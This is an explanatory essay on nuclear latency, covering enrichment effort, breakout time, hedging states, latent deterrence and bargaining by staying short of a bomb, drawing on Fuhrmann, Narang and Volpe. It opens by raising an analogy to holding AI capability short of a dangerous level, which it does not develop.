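# Nuclear latency as a bargaining chip, and whether AI capability could be used the same way

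## What nuclear latency is and how closeness to a bomb is measured

Nuclear latency is the technical capacity to build nuclear weapons, held by a state that has not built them. Japan is the usual example. It has a large civilian nuclear industry and could probably build a weapon quickly if its government decided to. Journalists sometimes say Japan is a screwdriver's turn away from a bomb, which the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, calls a bit of an exaggeration. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. According to Fuhrmann's data, in nearly every year since the 1940s, far more countries have been able to build them than have done so.

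Some of these states have tried to get something in return for holding back. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, announced that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked, and added that the choice depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". The episode opens Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), the theoretical chapter of the same book. Other governments have wanted aid, or firmer protection from an ally, in return for not acquiring nuclear weapons. A government or company could try a similar bargain with artificial intelligence, keeping a capability just short of a dangerous level and asking for something in return. Nuclear bargaining starts from the technical question of how near the state is to a bomb.

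### From ore to weapon

A state that wants a usable nuclear weapon has to obtain fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), build a device to detonate it, and fit that device to a missile or an aircraft. Specialists broadly agree that obtaining the material is the hardest part. Engineers had a working design for a crude bomb by 1945, but making the material takes industrial plants that few countries have managed to build.

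Uranium is hard to turn into bomb material because its isotopes, variants of the element that differ only in mass, are hard to separate. About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, which a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical and only about one percent heavier. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Workers first concentrate the ore into a solid called yellowcake, then convert it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Most modern plants feed the gas into centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall and leave the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge adds very little enrichment, so operators connect hundreds or thousands of them in cascades.

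The other route uses a reactor. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, but a running reactor turns some of the uranium-238 in its fuel into plutonium. Reprocessing means dissolving the used fuel and chemically separating the plutonium. Chemical separation is simpler in principle than sorting isotopes, but used fuel is so radioactive that operators must work by remote control behind heavy shielding.

Both processes have civilian uses, which makes them politically contentious. Fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5 percent uranium-235, fuel for research reactors can contain 20 percent, and weapons uranium contains about 90 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The same centrifuges can produce all of these if the operator passes the gas through enough stages. Several countries have separated plutonium to reuse it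 as reactor fuel. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, cites an estimate of about 540 tons of separated plutonium in the world in 2020, of which some 316 tons were civilian. At eight kilograms per first-generation bomb, the civilian plutonium would be enough for more than 39,000 bombs.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bars most of its members from building nuclear weapons and in exchange protects their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, point out that a member in good standing can therefore acquire latency without breaking the treaty. The United States has tried to stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing plants while often encouraging the export of reactors, which on their own do not give a state separated bomb material.

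The record of states that tried to develop centrifuges shows how hard the first step is. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann counts eighteen countries that tried and seven that succeeded, using a 2005 survey that he updated for Iran. The seven took an average of ten years to open a first demonstration facility and fifteen to reach a large plant; Iran took twenty-one. The averages across all enrichment and reprocessing methods are shorter, at about six years to prove the technology and ten to produce a significant quantity of material. A state with a working plant can be a decade or more ahead of one that starts from nothing.

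Those averages come from the countries that tried, many of them poor or under pressure from abroad, so they may not show how fast a rich state in a hurry could move. The United States had made little progress on either process when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and it had a deliverable bomb by July 1945. Fuhrmann thinks a highly industrialised country without any such plant might now do it in under a year if it made the bomb its top national priority.

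### Why most of the work comes early

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Suppose a plant takes in *F* kilograms of feed and splits it into *P* kilograms of enriched product and *W* kilograms of depleted leftovers, the "tails". Write *f*, *p* and *w* for the share of uranium-235 in each. Nothing disappears, so the masses have to balance:

F = P + W and F·f = P·p + W·w

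The work then depends on a value function, which assigns a number to each concentration *x*:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture approaches pure samples of either one. The formula adds the values of the enriched and depleted streams the plant produces, then subtracts the value of the feed.

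According to the balance equations, making one kilogram of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium (0.711 percent), with tails of 0.3 percent, requires about 218.2 kilograms of feed and leaves 217.2 kilograms of tails. Since V(0.90) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869, the separative work is 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869, or about 193 units.

If the feed is uranium already enriched to 60 percent and the tails leave at 20 percent, one kilogram of product needs only 1.75 kilograms of feed and leaves 0.75 kilograms of tails. With V(0.60) = 0.081 and V(0.20) = 0.832, the work is 1.758 + 0.624 − 0.142, or about 2.2 units, which is a little over one percent of the work needed when starting from natural uranium.

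Enrichment percentages are a misleading measure of how close uranium is to bomb material, because most of the unwanted atoms are removed at low percentages. For every seven atoms of uranium-235, natural uranium contains 993 other atoms. That number falls to 133 at 5 percent enrichment, 28 at 20 percent, and fewer than five at 60 percent. Uranium at 60 percent is therefore much more than two thirds of the way to 90 percent. The table applies the same formula to one kilogram of 90 percent uranium, with tails of 0.3 percent at every stage.

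| Enrichment reached | Work done so far (units) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (upper end of power-reactor fuel) | 137 | 71% |
| 20% (research-reactor fuel) | 174 | 90% |
| 60% | 188 | 98% |
| 90% (weapons) | 193 | 100% |

The 20 percent row matches the rule of thumb in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) that enriching uranium to that level takes about nine tenths of the total work. With 0.3 percent tails, the last stretch from 60 to 90 percent would take about 4.5 units instead of 2.2. A state in a hurry can halve this work by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails, but it then needs an extra quarter of a kilogram of feed for each kilogram of product.

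### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough bomb material for one weapon after deciding to do so. "Enough" usually means a "significant quantity" as defined by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reproduces the agency's cautious definition, which is the approximate amount with which one cannot rule out the manufacture of an explosive device, allowing for material lost in processing. Experienced weapons states can build a weapon with less.

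About 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Producing that much takes some 5,360 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, from natural uranium, but about 62 from uranium already enriched to 60 percent. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year would need about thirteen months if it started with natural uranium. If it started with 49 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, it would need four and a half days, before any allowance for rearranging the cascades, breakdowns and waste.

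So a state can shorten its breakout time a great deal without adding centrifuges, by running the ones it has and keeping the enriched uranium. Negotiators who want a longer breakout time therefore have to cap the stockpile as well as the centrifuges. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did both, and the US government calculated that Iran would then need at least a year. By May 2025, the agreement no longer constrained Iran, which had a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated Iran's breakout time that month at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service.

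Breakout time is given as a single number, but analysts have to estimate how efficient each type of centrifuge is, how fast the operator could reconfigure the cascades, how many machines would break, and how much material would be wasted. Years of inspection reports make the estimates fairly solid for Iran's oldest centrifuge model, but there is little data on newer models. In June 2020, estimates of Iran's breakout time ranged from three to six months, according to the Arms Control Association. The usual calculation also covers only declared plants, so it would miss enrichment at a secret site. American officials long thought Iran was more likely to use a secret site than one under inspection.

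A bigger confusion is about the steps that follow breakout. At the end of the breakout period, a state has enriched gas. It still has to turn the gas into metal, cast and machine a core, and surround the core with explosives that compress it evenly from all sides (the "implosion" design that Iran once worked on). Then it has to make the assembly small and sturdy enough for a missile. It may also want to test the design, or to have several bombs before anyone finds out about the first. Estimates of how long this takes vary widely. An American official told the Congressional Research Service in 2022 that Iran would need about a year for weaponisation, meaning everything except producing the material. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, said "several months" in 2023 without giving his assumptions. The estimate in a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 was about two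 years for the bomb.

Together, these estimates suggest that breakout time is a poor guide to the date of a first weapon. When the 2015 agreement was concluded, American intelligence estimated that Iran would need a year to produce the material and a year for the other steps, and assumed that it could do both at once, for a total of about a year. By 2022 the time for the material had fallen to as little as a week, but the other steps would still take about a year, so the official estimate of the time to a usable weapon had hardly changed.

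Watching the material is still useful because enrichment takes place in large plants where inspectors can count machines and weigh gas. A state can do much of the later work in small workshops that are easier to hide, and once the material has left the plant, outsiders may not know where to look. Breakout time is therefore a fair measure of how long others have to notice and interfere at the stage they can see best. An American official told the Congressional Research Service that it was a useful metric for setting negotiating goals. Even using it this way depends on inspectors having access. IAEA inspectors left Iran after the American and Israeli air strikes of June 2025, and the current timeline is unclear.

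Estimates are even less precise where no agreement has forced governments to publish figures. The Defense Intelligence Agency said in 1999 that Japan could build a crude device within one year. Some other analysts have suggested less than six months, and others two years.

### Capability and intention

Breakout time measures what a state could do, not what its leaders want. Much of the confusion in public discussion comes from conflating the two, often through the word "hedging", which means a policy of keeping the option to build weapons without deciding to build them. Levite (2002/03), in *Never Say Never Again*, used the idea to help explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that forecasters in the 1960s predicted never appeared. Many governments had reversed course, held back or hedged, which Levite attributed mainly to a political climate that the United States had created.

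In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Vipin Narang (2017) identifies four ways states pursue the bomb: hedging, sprinting for it openly, hiding the effort, and pursuing it under the protection of a great power. His later book divides hedgers by what holds them back, and MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* gives his examples. Japan and Germany are "insurance hedgers", worried that the United States might one day abandon them. Argentina and Brazil are "technical hedgers", which have many of the pieces in place but have not moved to turn them into weapons. Sweden and Switzerland are "hard hedgers", which have weaker ties to Washington and disagree at home about whether to have a bomb. *Seeking the Bomb*, the Arms Control Association's review of the book, quotes the hard hedger's position as "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never".

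Latency and hedging do not always occur together. The Netherlands operates large plants for sensitive nuclear work, yet Whitlark and Mehta find no weapons programme in its past. Narang lists South Korea as a hedger, but Fuhrmann (2025) notes in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* that its enrichment and reprocessing work has never gone beyond the laboratory and that it cannot at present make enough material for one bomb. Whitlark and Mehta put Spain among the countries that only ever had an energy programme, but Fuhrmann counts it as a hedger because in 1973 its government showed the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, a study of how quickly Spain could build a weapon.

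Fuhrmann considers a weapons programme active when the leadership has decided to develop the bomb, the work is a high national priority with broad support at home, and nobody intends to turn back. The American wartime project and Iraq's programme in the 1980s both meet this test. Such a state can still be technically latent until it assembles its first weapon, but latency is only a stage on its way to a bomb.

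Israel is at the other boundary, between latent and armed states. It probably assembled its first bomb in 1967, and other governments have long treated it as a nuclear power. But it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so on paper it might look like a latent state with an unusually short breakout time. Fuhrmann leaves Israel out from 1967 on, partly because counting an armed state as unarmed would make any caution its enemies showed look like evidence that latency deters.

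Counts of latent states depend on where researchers draw these lines. Fuhrmann's team, working with nuclear engineers, looked for every enrichment and reprocessing facility ever built and found about 250 sites in 33 countries. Whitlark and Mehta count 32 countries that have had latency at some point. Ten of those went on to acquire nuclear weapons, seventeen had a weapons programme at some point but never acquired a bomb, and five never had a programme. Fuhrmann's country count includes laboratory-scale work, so it is much larger than the number of countries that could have produced a bomb's worth of material at short notice.

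Drawing the line at working plants also has the awkward effect of separating countries that may be about equally close to a bomb. Fuhrmann compares Belgium and Argentina in the early 1980s. He argues that if both had tried to build a bomb as fast as they could, it would have been close and Belgium might have finished first. Belgium had run a reprocessing plant from 1966 to 1974 and still had the industry and the know-how, but unlike Argentina it no longer had an active programme. Fuhrmann finds no sign that anyone in the early 1980s worried about a Belgian bomb, while foreign governments did worry about an Argentine one. They had worried about Belgium earlier. In 1958, around the time Belgium was planning its plant, the CIA expected "strong pressures" there to build weapons if France and West Germany did so.

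Belgium and Argentina were both latent in 1982 under the broad definition, which is technical capacity without weapons. Belgium no longer qualified under Whitlark and Mehta's narrower definition, which requires a plant in operation. Fuhrmann prefers to look at active plants because they are expensive and visible, and so make rivals think about a bomb they might otherwise never have considered. The comparison only partly supports him, because Belgium was a member of NATO with no enemy it had to face alone, while Argentina went to war with Britain in 1982. White House staff predicted in May 1982 that a humiliating defeat would make an Argentine nuclear capability "virtually guaranteed". The war probably explains much of that prediction. Argentina's announcement that it had enriched uranium cannot explain it, because that came only in November 1983.

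### Threats and promises

Attention from rivals is of little use to a state unless it can turn that attention into influence, and political scientists distinguish two ways of doing so. Deterrence is using a threat to persuade another party not to act, as when the prospect of a fine keeps a driver from speeding. Compellence is using a threat to persuade another party to give or do something, as when a landlord threatens to evict a tenant who has not paid the rent. Yugoslavia's warning was an attempt at deterrence. A government that hints that it might build a bomb to get more foreign troops on its soil is closer to compellence, although an ally that already has troops there may see the same hint as a warning not to withdraw them.

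Either kind of threat needs assurance, the promise that the cost will not follow if the other side complies. A target that expects to be punished anyway has no reason to comply. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Fuhrmann quotes, argued that "One more step and I shoot" works only if it carries the message "And if you stop I won't." For a state with an enrichment plant, the assurance can be harder to convey than the threat, because the machines that make the threat believable are also the first thing the state would need if it had already decided to build the bomb.

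## How a state without weapons might deter an attack

States that already have nuclear weapons face nearly the reverse problem. Few governments expect an unprovoked nuclear attack in peacetime, so these states hardly need to promise restraint. Their threat to use nuclear weapons is harder to believe, because a strike would also have severe consequences for the state that carried it out. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 even though Britain had nuclear weapons. In 1961 President Kennedy thought that access to Berlin was not important enough to justify threatening nuclear war, and that the freedom of all Western Europe would have to be at stake.

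A latent state has no bomb to threaten with, but *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways it might still deter an attacker. Fuhrmann calls them deterrence by proliferation, by delayed attack and by doubt.

### Three ways to threaten without a bomb

Deterrence by proliferation is the threat to acquire nuclear weapons if another state crosses some line. The only punishment is that the weapons would exist, so the threat works only on governments that badly want to prevent that. Many governments do, partly because nuclear weapons make it more dangerous to attack the states that have them. The United States could overthrow the Iraqi government in 2003 and help to overthrow Libya's in 2011, but the same operation in North Korea would now risk nuclear war. More arsenals also mean more chances of an accident, and a leader who provokes a rival into building a bomb may lose political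 support at home. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, made such a threat in 1961, saying that Egypt would obtain atomic weapons "at any costs" if Israel built them. The Shah of Iran hinted at something similar in 1974, and the American ambassador in Tehran took it as a warning to Israel and Egypt.

In deterrence by delayed attack, the state threatens to build a bomb quickly and then use it on the attacker, days, months or even years after the attack. The delay is more plausible than it may seem because governments tend to consider nuclear weapons late in a war, when it is going badly. The first serious American attempt to exploit nuclear weapons in Vietnam, President Nixon's alert of October 1969, came about four years after the first US combat troops arrived. Fuhrmann's modern example is Japan, which has no bomb but could build one during a war that China or North Korea started.

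Deterrence by doubt depends on the attacker not knowing whether the bomb already exists. Inspectors and spies rarely see everything, and the closer a state gets to a bomb, the harder it is to rule out a finished weapon. In the early 1990s the CIA estimated a 50-50 chance that North Korea already had one or two bombs. Fuhrmann thinks this may have influenced some American officials who were considering an attack in 1994.

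| | Proliferation | Delayed attack | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | The state acquires nuclear weapons | A nuclear strike | A nuclear strike |
| Delay | Certain | Certain | Possible, but the attacker cannot be sure |
| Credibility | Easier to believe, but the harm is smaller | Harder to believe, but the harm is enormous | Harder to believe, but the harm is enormous |
| Need for assurance | Essential, and hard to meet | Less of a problem | Less of a problem |

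Yugoslavia's 1977 warning mixes these together. In Fuhrmann's account, General Kukoč coupled the threat to arm with a warning of world war, which adds a hint that Yugoslavia would use the bomb. Koch (1997), in *Yugoslavia's Nuclear Legacy*, quotes the general's remarks more fully and reads them as making a different demand. In that version, Kukoč complains about the monopoly that the "club" of nuclear powers was trying to establish, and suggests that Yugoslavia might think again if they did not disarm. That is closer to compellence than to deterrence. Both readings may be right. Some Yugoslav officers thought that nuclear weapons would deter the Soviet Union, and a party newspaper had suggested in 1975 that small ones would have "a sobering effect" on an invader.

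Whatever Kukoč was asking for, he had little to back it up. Officials at the Vinca institute near Belgrade later said that their laboratory had separated only a few grams of plutonium, and a bomb takes kilograms. His implied promise was also weak, because his government had already chosen to pursue weapons when he said that the choice depended on others. *Tito's Nuclear Legacy* (Potter, Miljanic and Slaus, 2000) draws partly on the experience of Miljanic and Slaus, two physicists involved in the Yugoslav programme. Slaus attended a secret meeting at army headquarters in June 1974, less than a month after India's first nuclear test, where military officers told the heads of the research institutes to use civilian nuclear power as a cover for weapons work. The government nevertheless spent little on the project until 1982 and gave it up in 1987.

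In January 1977, before the general spoke, an American study funded by the Ford Foundation listed Yugoslavia among the insecure states that might build a bomb, together with Israel, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan. Nobody invaded Yugoslavia, but there is no evidence that the general's warning was the reason.

Fuhrmann uses Iraq in 1990 and 1991 to illustrate doubt. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein ordered a crash programme to produce a crude nuclear device by April 1991. As the American-led coalition prepared its ground attack, its commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Iraq might already have a bomb and might use it on his troops. Colin Powell, then the most senior US military officer, had similar worries. The coalition still began bombing on 17 January, sent in ground forces on 24 February, and had retaken Kuwait four days later, several weeks before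 Saddam's target date. The case shows that a state without nuclear weapons can make generals worry that it has them, but this worry did not deter the attack.

### Why the delay matters

All three methods are weaker than a finished arsenal, mainly because the punishment comes late or might never come. Fuhrmann does not put his argument as a formula, but a simple one captures much of it. Suppose a government expects to gain *B* from attacking a latent state, after counting the ordinary costs of war. Let *C* be the harm it would suffer if the latent state got the bomb, *a* the probability of that happening if it attacks, and *r* the probability if it does not. If the bomb would arrive after *t* years, and the government counts each year's delay as shrinking a cost by a factor *d*, then it should hold back when

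(a − r) × dᵗ × C > B

If *C* = 100, *a* = 0.6, *r* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.9, a two-year delay makes the left side 40.5, so the threat deters any attack worth less than that. With a ten-year delay, the left side falls to 17.4. A nuclear strike would do much more harm, so the threat of a delayed strike can deter even if the strike is unlikely. A one percent chance of a harm of 10,000 in two years is still an expected harm of 81 after discounting.

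Some research in criminology finds that slow punishment deters less than swift punishment. A leader has extra reasons to discount delayed punishment, because by the time the rival has its bomb, he may be out of office, or enough may have happened for him to blame someone else.

The formula applies only if the government thinks about *C* at all. A leader planning an attack naturally asks whether it will start a big war. It takes more foresight to ask whether the attack will cause the victim to build a bomb in three years' time, and more still to ask whether the victim will build one during the war and use it. A leader who thinks of the country as non-nuclear may never ask either of these last two questions.

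An attacker may also expect to escape the punishment by stopping the latent state from building a weapon. It could impose sanctions, offer aid, bomb the plants, or win the war before the weapon is ready. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered and divided Poland in little more than a month in 1939. To deter an invasion that fast, a state would have to assemble a bomb within days, which Fuhrmann thinks is probably impossible for any country that does not already have one. A state that is five years from a weapon also cannot use it to deter an enemy that needs four years to occupy the country. In the formula, *a* falls to about zero because the government that would have carried out the threat no longer exists.

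Latency could therefore plausibly deter only a fairly narrow range of attacks. The attack has to be serious enough for the victim to think a bomb worth having, but slow or limited enough that the victim can still build one. A state with a strong conventional army is more likely to hold out that long, but it also needs the bomb less. Of the three methods, only doubt could work against a quick conquest, and only if the invader believes that a weapon may exist and that he could not destroy it first.

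### The cost of carrying out the threat

Building a bomb would also hurt the state that built it. The state would have to divert money from other things and could expect sanctions and damaged relations with countries it relies on, perhaps including its own protector. The Brookings Institution estimated that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on its nuclear forces between 1940 and 1996, though a few crude weapons would cost far less. A state that carries out its threat to build would also find it hard to make the threat again. South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them, so other governments have good reason to treat building them as permanent. Using the bomb in war would harm the state far more than building it. A challenger that knows this may conclude that the latent state is bluffing.

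The threat can also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. If a government thinks its rival is about to get the bomb, it may decide to strike while it still can. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants. A state might also go to war over something else, such as a disputed border, before its neighbour becomes much stronger. Rivals may also arm themselves. American intelligence warned in 1981 that the emergence of latent states could set off "a process of destabilizing counter-actions". Deterring by doubt carries the greatest danger, because it depends on encouraging the suspicion most likely to provoke a strike.

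### When the theory expects it to work

Fuhrmann argues that three conditions make these problems more manageable: a working enrichment or reprocessing capability that others know about, high stakes, and restraint. He restates them in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann 2026).

Having enrichment plants shortens the time a state needs to build a bomb, so an attacker has less time to stop it and less reason to discount the threat. The plants also draw attention to the possibility. Any government can easily say that it might build a bomb, but an enrichment plant is expensive and often brings foreign pressure, so a government that builds one is probably serious about keeping the option open. The plants can deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about them. The owner can announce them, or foreign intelligence can find them, as the United States did with Iran's enrichment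 plant near Qom three years before disclosing it publicly.

High stakes make a threat to build a bomb believable, because a state in serious danger might well build one despite the drawbacks. China pushed hard for a bomb after its confrontation with the United States over the Taiwan Strait in 1954 and 1955. India approved work on a nuclear explosive after it had fought a border war with China and China had tested a bomb. The stakes were much lower when Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006. Japan sent up fighters, but nobody would expect it to build nuclear weapons over such an incident, so its latency could hardly have deterred one.

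A state shows restraint when others can see that it is not racing to build a bomb. It can join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with it, let inspectors in, and avoid work that is only useful for a weapon, such as preparing a test site. Fuhrmann allows for some interest in building a bomb, so long as the state has no dedicated programme to do so.

In the formula, restraint lowers *r*, the chance that the state gets the bomb if left alone. With the earlier numbers and a two-year delay, raising *r* from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the deterrent from 40.5 to 8.1. If *r* reaches 0.8 while *a* stays at 0.6, the deterrent becomes negative. The rival then thinks an attack would make a bomb less likely, so the nuclear programme gives it a reason to attack. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, reasoned this way in 1981 when he said that without an attack Israel would have had to watch Iraq build several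 bombs.

Restraint weakens deterrence by doubt. A state that persuades its rivals it is not building a bomb also largely persuades them that it does not have one. They may then believe that, for a period, they can attack without risking immediate nuclear retaliation. A state racing to a bomb loses deterrence by proliferation, because its rivals expect it to get the bomb whatever they do, but it gains some deterrence by doubt.

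*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* presents the conditions for deterrence as a decision tree. The first test is whether the state has enrichment or reprocessing capability. If it doesn't, the theory predicts that deterrence will fail, because building a bomb would take too long and nothing has alerted the attacker to the possibility of one. Fuhrmann puts Poland in this group, regardless of what its politicians say about nuclear weapons. If the state does have the capability, the next test is whether the stakes are high. For Japan, they would be high in an invasion but not in a brief violation of its airspace.

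The tree's last branch depends on whether the state shows restraint. According to the tree, a restrained state such as Japan could deter by proliferation or delayed attack, but is unlikely to deter by doubt or provoke a dangerous reaction from rivals. A state that is racing, as Iraq was in the 1980s, could deter by delayed attack or doubt, but is unlikely to deter by proliferation. Its rivals are also unlikely to leave it alone, and may strike or arm themselves.

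Even under favourable conditions, Fuhrmann's theory predicts only "possible success". He expects the benefits to be small and unreliable, since an attacker may be impulsive, misjudge the situation or want the prize enough to attack anyway. Restraint may also fail to prevent an arms race if the rival is afraid of another country. South Korea could not have talked North Korea out of its first nuclear test in 2006 by promising not to build nuclear weapons, because North Korea was more worried about the United States. Almost no single failure could disprove a theory this cautious, so a better test is to check statistically whether latent states do better on average.

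### Are scattered programmes safer from attack?

Fuhrmann argues that by the time a country has enrichment or reprocessing, its programme is usually too spread out to destroy in one raid. Brazil, for example, has nine sensitive fuel-cycle plants and six reactors across four of its states. Centrifuges are also easy to move. Libya moved its centrifuges to a new site in 2002 because it feared an attack, and shortly before the Gulf War the Iraqi scientist Mahdi Obeidi buried centrifuge components under a rose bush in his garden. The risk of spreading radioactive material may also deter attackers from bombing a working nuclear plant, and the scientists' knowledge would survive the bombing.

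Israel's two best-known raids on reactors fit this account, because in both cases a single raid could plausibly disable the country's nuclear programme. In 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, on which the Iraqi programme then heavily depended. In 2007 it destroyed a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar, and Israeli officials were confident that Syria had no other site.

Israel's attacks on the two reactors are only weak evidence that a scattered programme would have been safe. Israel may have attacked because there was only one main target in each case, or because neither reactor had started running and so there was little radiation to release. Both cases fit either explanation. Testing the claim would also require a case in which Israel considered attacking a large, dispersed programme and decided not to. Iran had a large, dispersed programme, with several known sites and one enrichment plant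 deep under a mountain, and the United States and Israel bombed it in June 2025.

Dispersal probably makes a programme harder to destroy permanently. Iraq rebuilt after the attack on Osirak and was trying to make a bomb again by 1990. But dispersal will not necessarily deter an attack, because the attacker may be content with a delay of a few years or may plan to strike again.

### Could the ability to rebuild replace arsenals?

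People argued about deterrence without weapons long before they studied today's latent states. In *The Abolition* (1984), the American writer Jonathan Schell proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. According to the historian Martin Sherwin, interviewed in Library of America's *Martin J. Sherwin*, Schell was answering critics who said his previous book described the horrors of nuclear war but gave no way to get rid of the weapons. Michael Mazarr developed the idea in the 1990s under the name "virtual nuclear arsenals".

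The proposal starts from the fact that nobody can unlearn how to make a bomb. Schell concluded that disarmament could at least buy time. As The Peace Calendar explained in its review, removing warheads from missiles delays a possible annihilation by the time needed to put them back, and dismantling the warheads delays it further. A false alarm could no longer start a nuclear war within minutes. Critics mostly accepted this part, though a reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that the proposal still left the world living under nuclear deterrence. It did, as Schell intended, because he wanted to keep deterrence but remove the ability to launch at a moment's notice. Acton (2016), in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, notes that the idea appeals to realist arguments about self-help, the view that states must look after their own security. It requires little trust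 between governments.

The scheme requires leaders to look further ahead than ordinary nuclear deterrence does. Schell compared them to chess players who had become good enough to call off the game four moves before checkmate instead of two. Sir Michael Quinlan, a former official in the British Ministry of Defence, replied in 2007 that it would be imprudent to count on such wisdom everywhere. His objection seems strong to me only for some leaders, because most governments with a serious foreign ministry would notice that a former nuclear power could rearm, but the scheme needs every government to notice every time.

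The latent powers would also need time to rebuild. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz doubted they would have enough, since a fast enough invasion would be over before the first new warhead was ready. Schell's former nuclear powers would start with designs, materials and trained staff, so they could rebuild much faster than a country making its first bomb, but their plants would still have to survive the opening attack.

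Schell's last assumption was that nobody would gain by rebuilding first, because everyone would know that the others could follow. Waltz (1997) disagreed in *Thoughts About Virtual Nuclear Arsenals*, arguing that in a crisis each state would hurry to rearm for fear that another would exploit a brief monopoly. Thomas Schelling had seen the same danger in 1962, and thought it might lead a state to start a preventive war. This is probably the most damaging objection, because it applies even if every leader is far-sighted. Leaders who foresee a race to rearm have reason to start sooner. Waltz did not object to small arsenals. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* he argued that very few weapons would be enough to deter an attack, provided that they could survive a first strike and hit back.

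The strategist Colin Gray called the idea of a latent deterrent "appallingly poor". Mazarr was more careful than his critics sometimes suggest. He included Waltz's objections in a book he edited, and conceded there that the idea was still too rudimentary for anyone to make a final case for it.

Nobody has been able to test this, because the world Schell described has never existed. Fuhrmann points out that even if the critics are right that latency couldn't replace arsenals, it could still deter some attacks in a world where some countries are armed. Existing arsenals weaken Waltz's fear of a race, since a newly armed state would have no monopoly to exploit, but they also weaken the threat of delayed attack. If Japan built a crude bomb during a war with China, it would have to consider using it against a country with a large arsenal that could retaliate at once.

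## How a state might extract concessions by staying short of a bomb

Nuclear weapons are better for deterring invasion than for extracting concessions. If a nuclear-armed government demands a province or a trade agreement and the other side refuses, the government has to back down or start a nuclear war, and the other side can guess that it will back down. Volpe (2015), in his doctoral dissertation, *Proliferation Persuasion*, argues that a state with an enrichment plant and no bomb can more easily make its demands believable. It only has to keep its programme moving, which leaves the "last clear chance" to prevent a bomb with the government that received the demand.

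The government asked for concessions is usually the American one. Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, explains why it might agree. An enemy with even a few nuclear weapons could offset much of America's superiority in conventional forces. An ally with its own bomb could drag the United States into a local war and limit American freedom to act.

### Enough capability to threaten, but not too much to promise

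As a state gets closer to a bomb, its threat to build one becomes easier to believe and its promise not to becomes harder to believe. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, calls this a credibility dilemma and concludes that a state bargains best from a middle range of capability. He developed the argument in a book, *Leveraging Latency* (2023), where he calls the dilemma the threat-assurance trade-off (New Books Network interview page, *Tristan A. Volpe, "Leveraging Latency"*).

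In his dissertation, Volpe counts a state as bargaining with its nuclear programme only if it makes a demand, ties its future nuclear choices to whether that demand is met, and operates an enrichment or reprocessing plant. This definition excludes Iraq in the 1980s, because Saddam Hussein wanted the bomb itself and did not offer to trade it. It also excludes Argentina and Brazil, whose governments never linked a threat to their programmes.

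The lower end of the range is the point at which a plant starts working. Before that, the threat is weak because the state may never master the technology, and other governments can still stop the programme fairly easily. They can bomb an unfinished reactor, as Israel did in Iraq and Syria, or put pressure on whoever is selling the equipment. South Korea tried to bargain with a French reprocessing plant that it had contracted for but not built, and American pressure forced it to cancel the contract.

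A state reaches the upper edge when it has enough material for one weapon or could make it at short notice. With a breakout time of a week, its leaders might hope to finish before anyone could stop them. A state this close has to do much more to reassure others, such as shipping out its stockpile or dismantling machines, than a less advanced state, which may only have to stop where it is.

Volpe describes several ways to make the promise hold. A state can leave its plants above ground, where an enemy could bomb them, or rely on foreign suppliers who could cut off its reactor fuel. It can accept aid that stops if it breaks the agreement. A third country can guarantee the promise, but only if it is willing to punish a breach. Washington wanted China to do this with North Korea, but China responded tepidly to the first North Korean nuclear test in 2006. Domestic politics can also help if a ruling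 party or an elite comes to depend on the benefits of staying non-nuclear.

The timing of concessions also matters. Allies trust each other enough for the state offering concessions to deliver most of them at the start, but enemies usually have to move in small steps, with each side watching what the other does before taking the next one.

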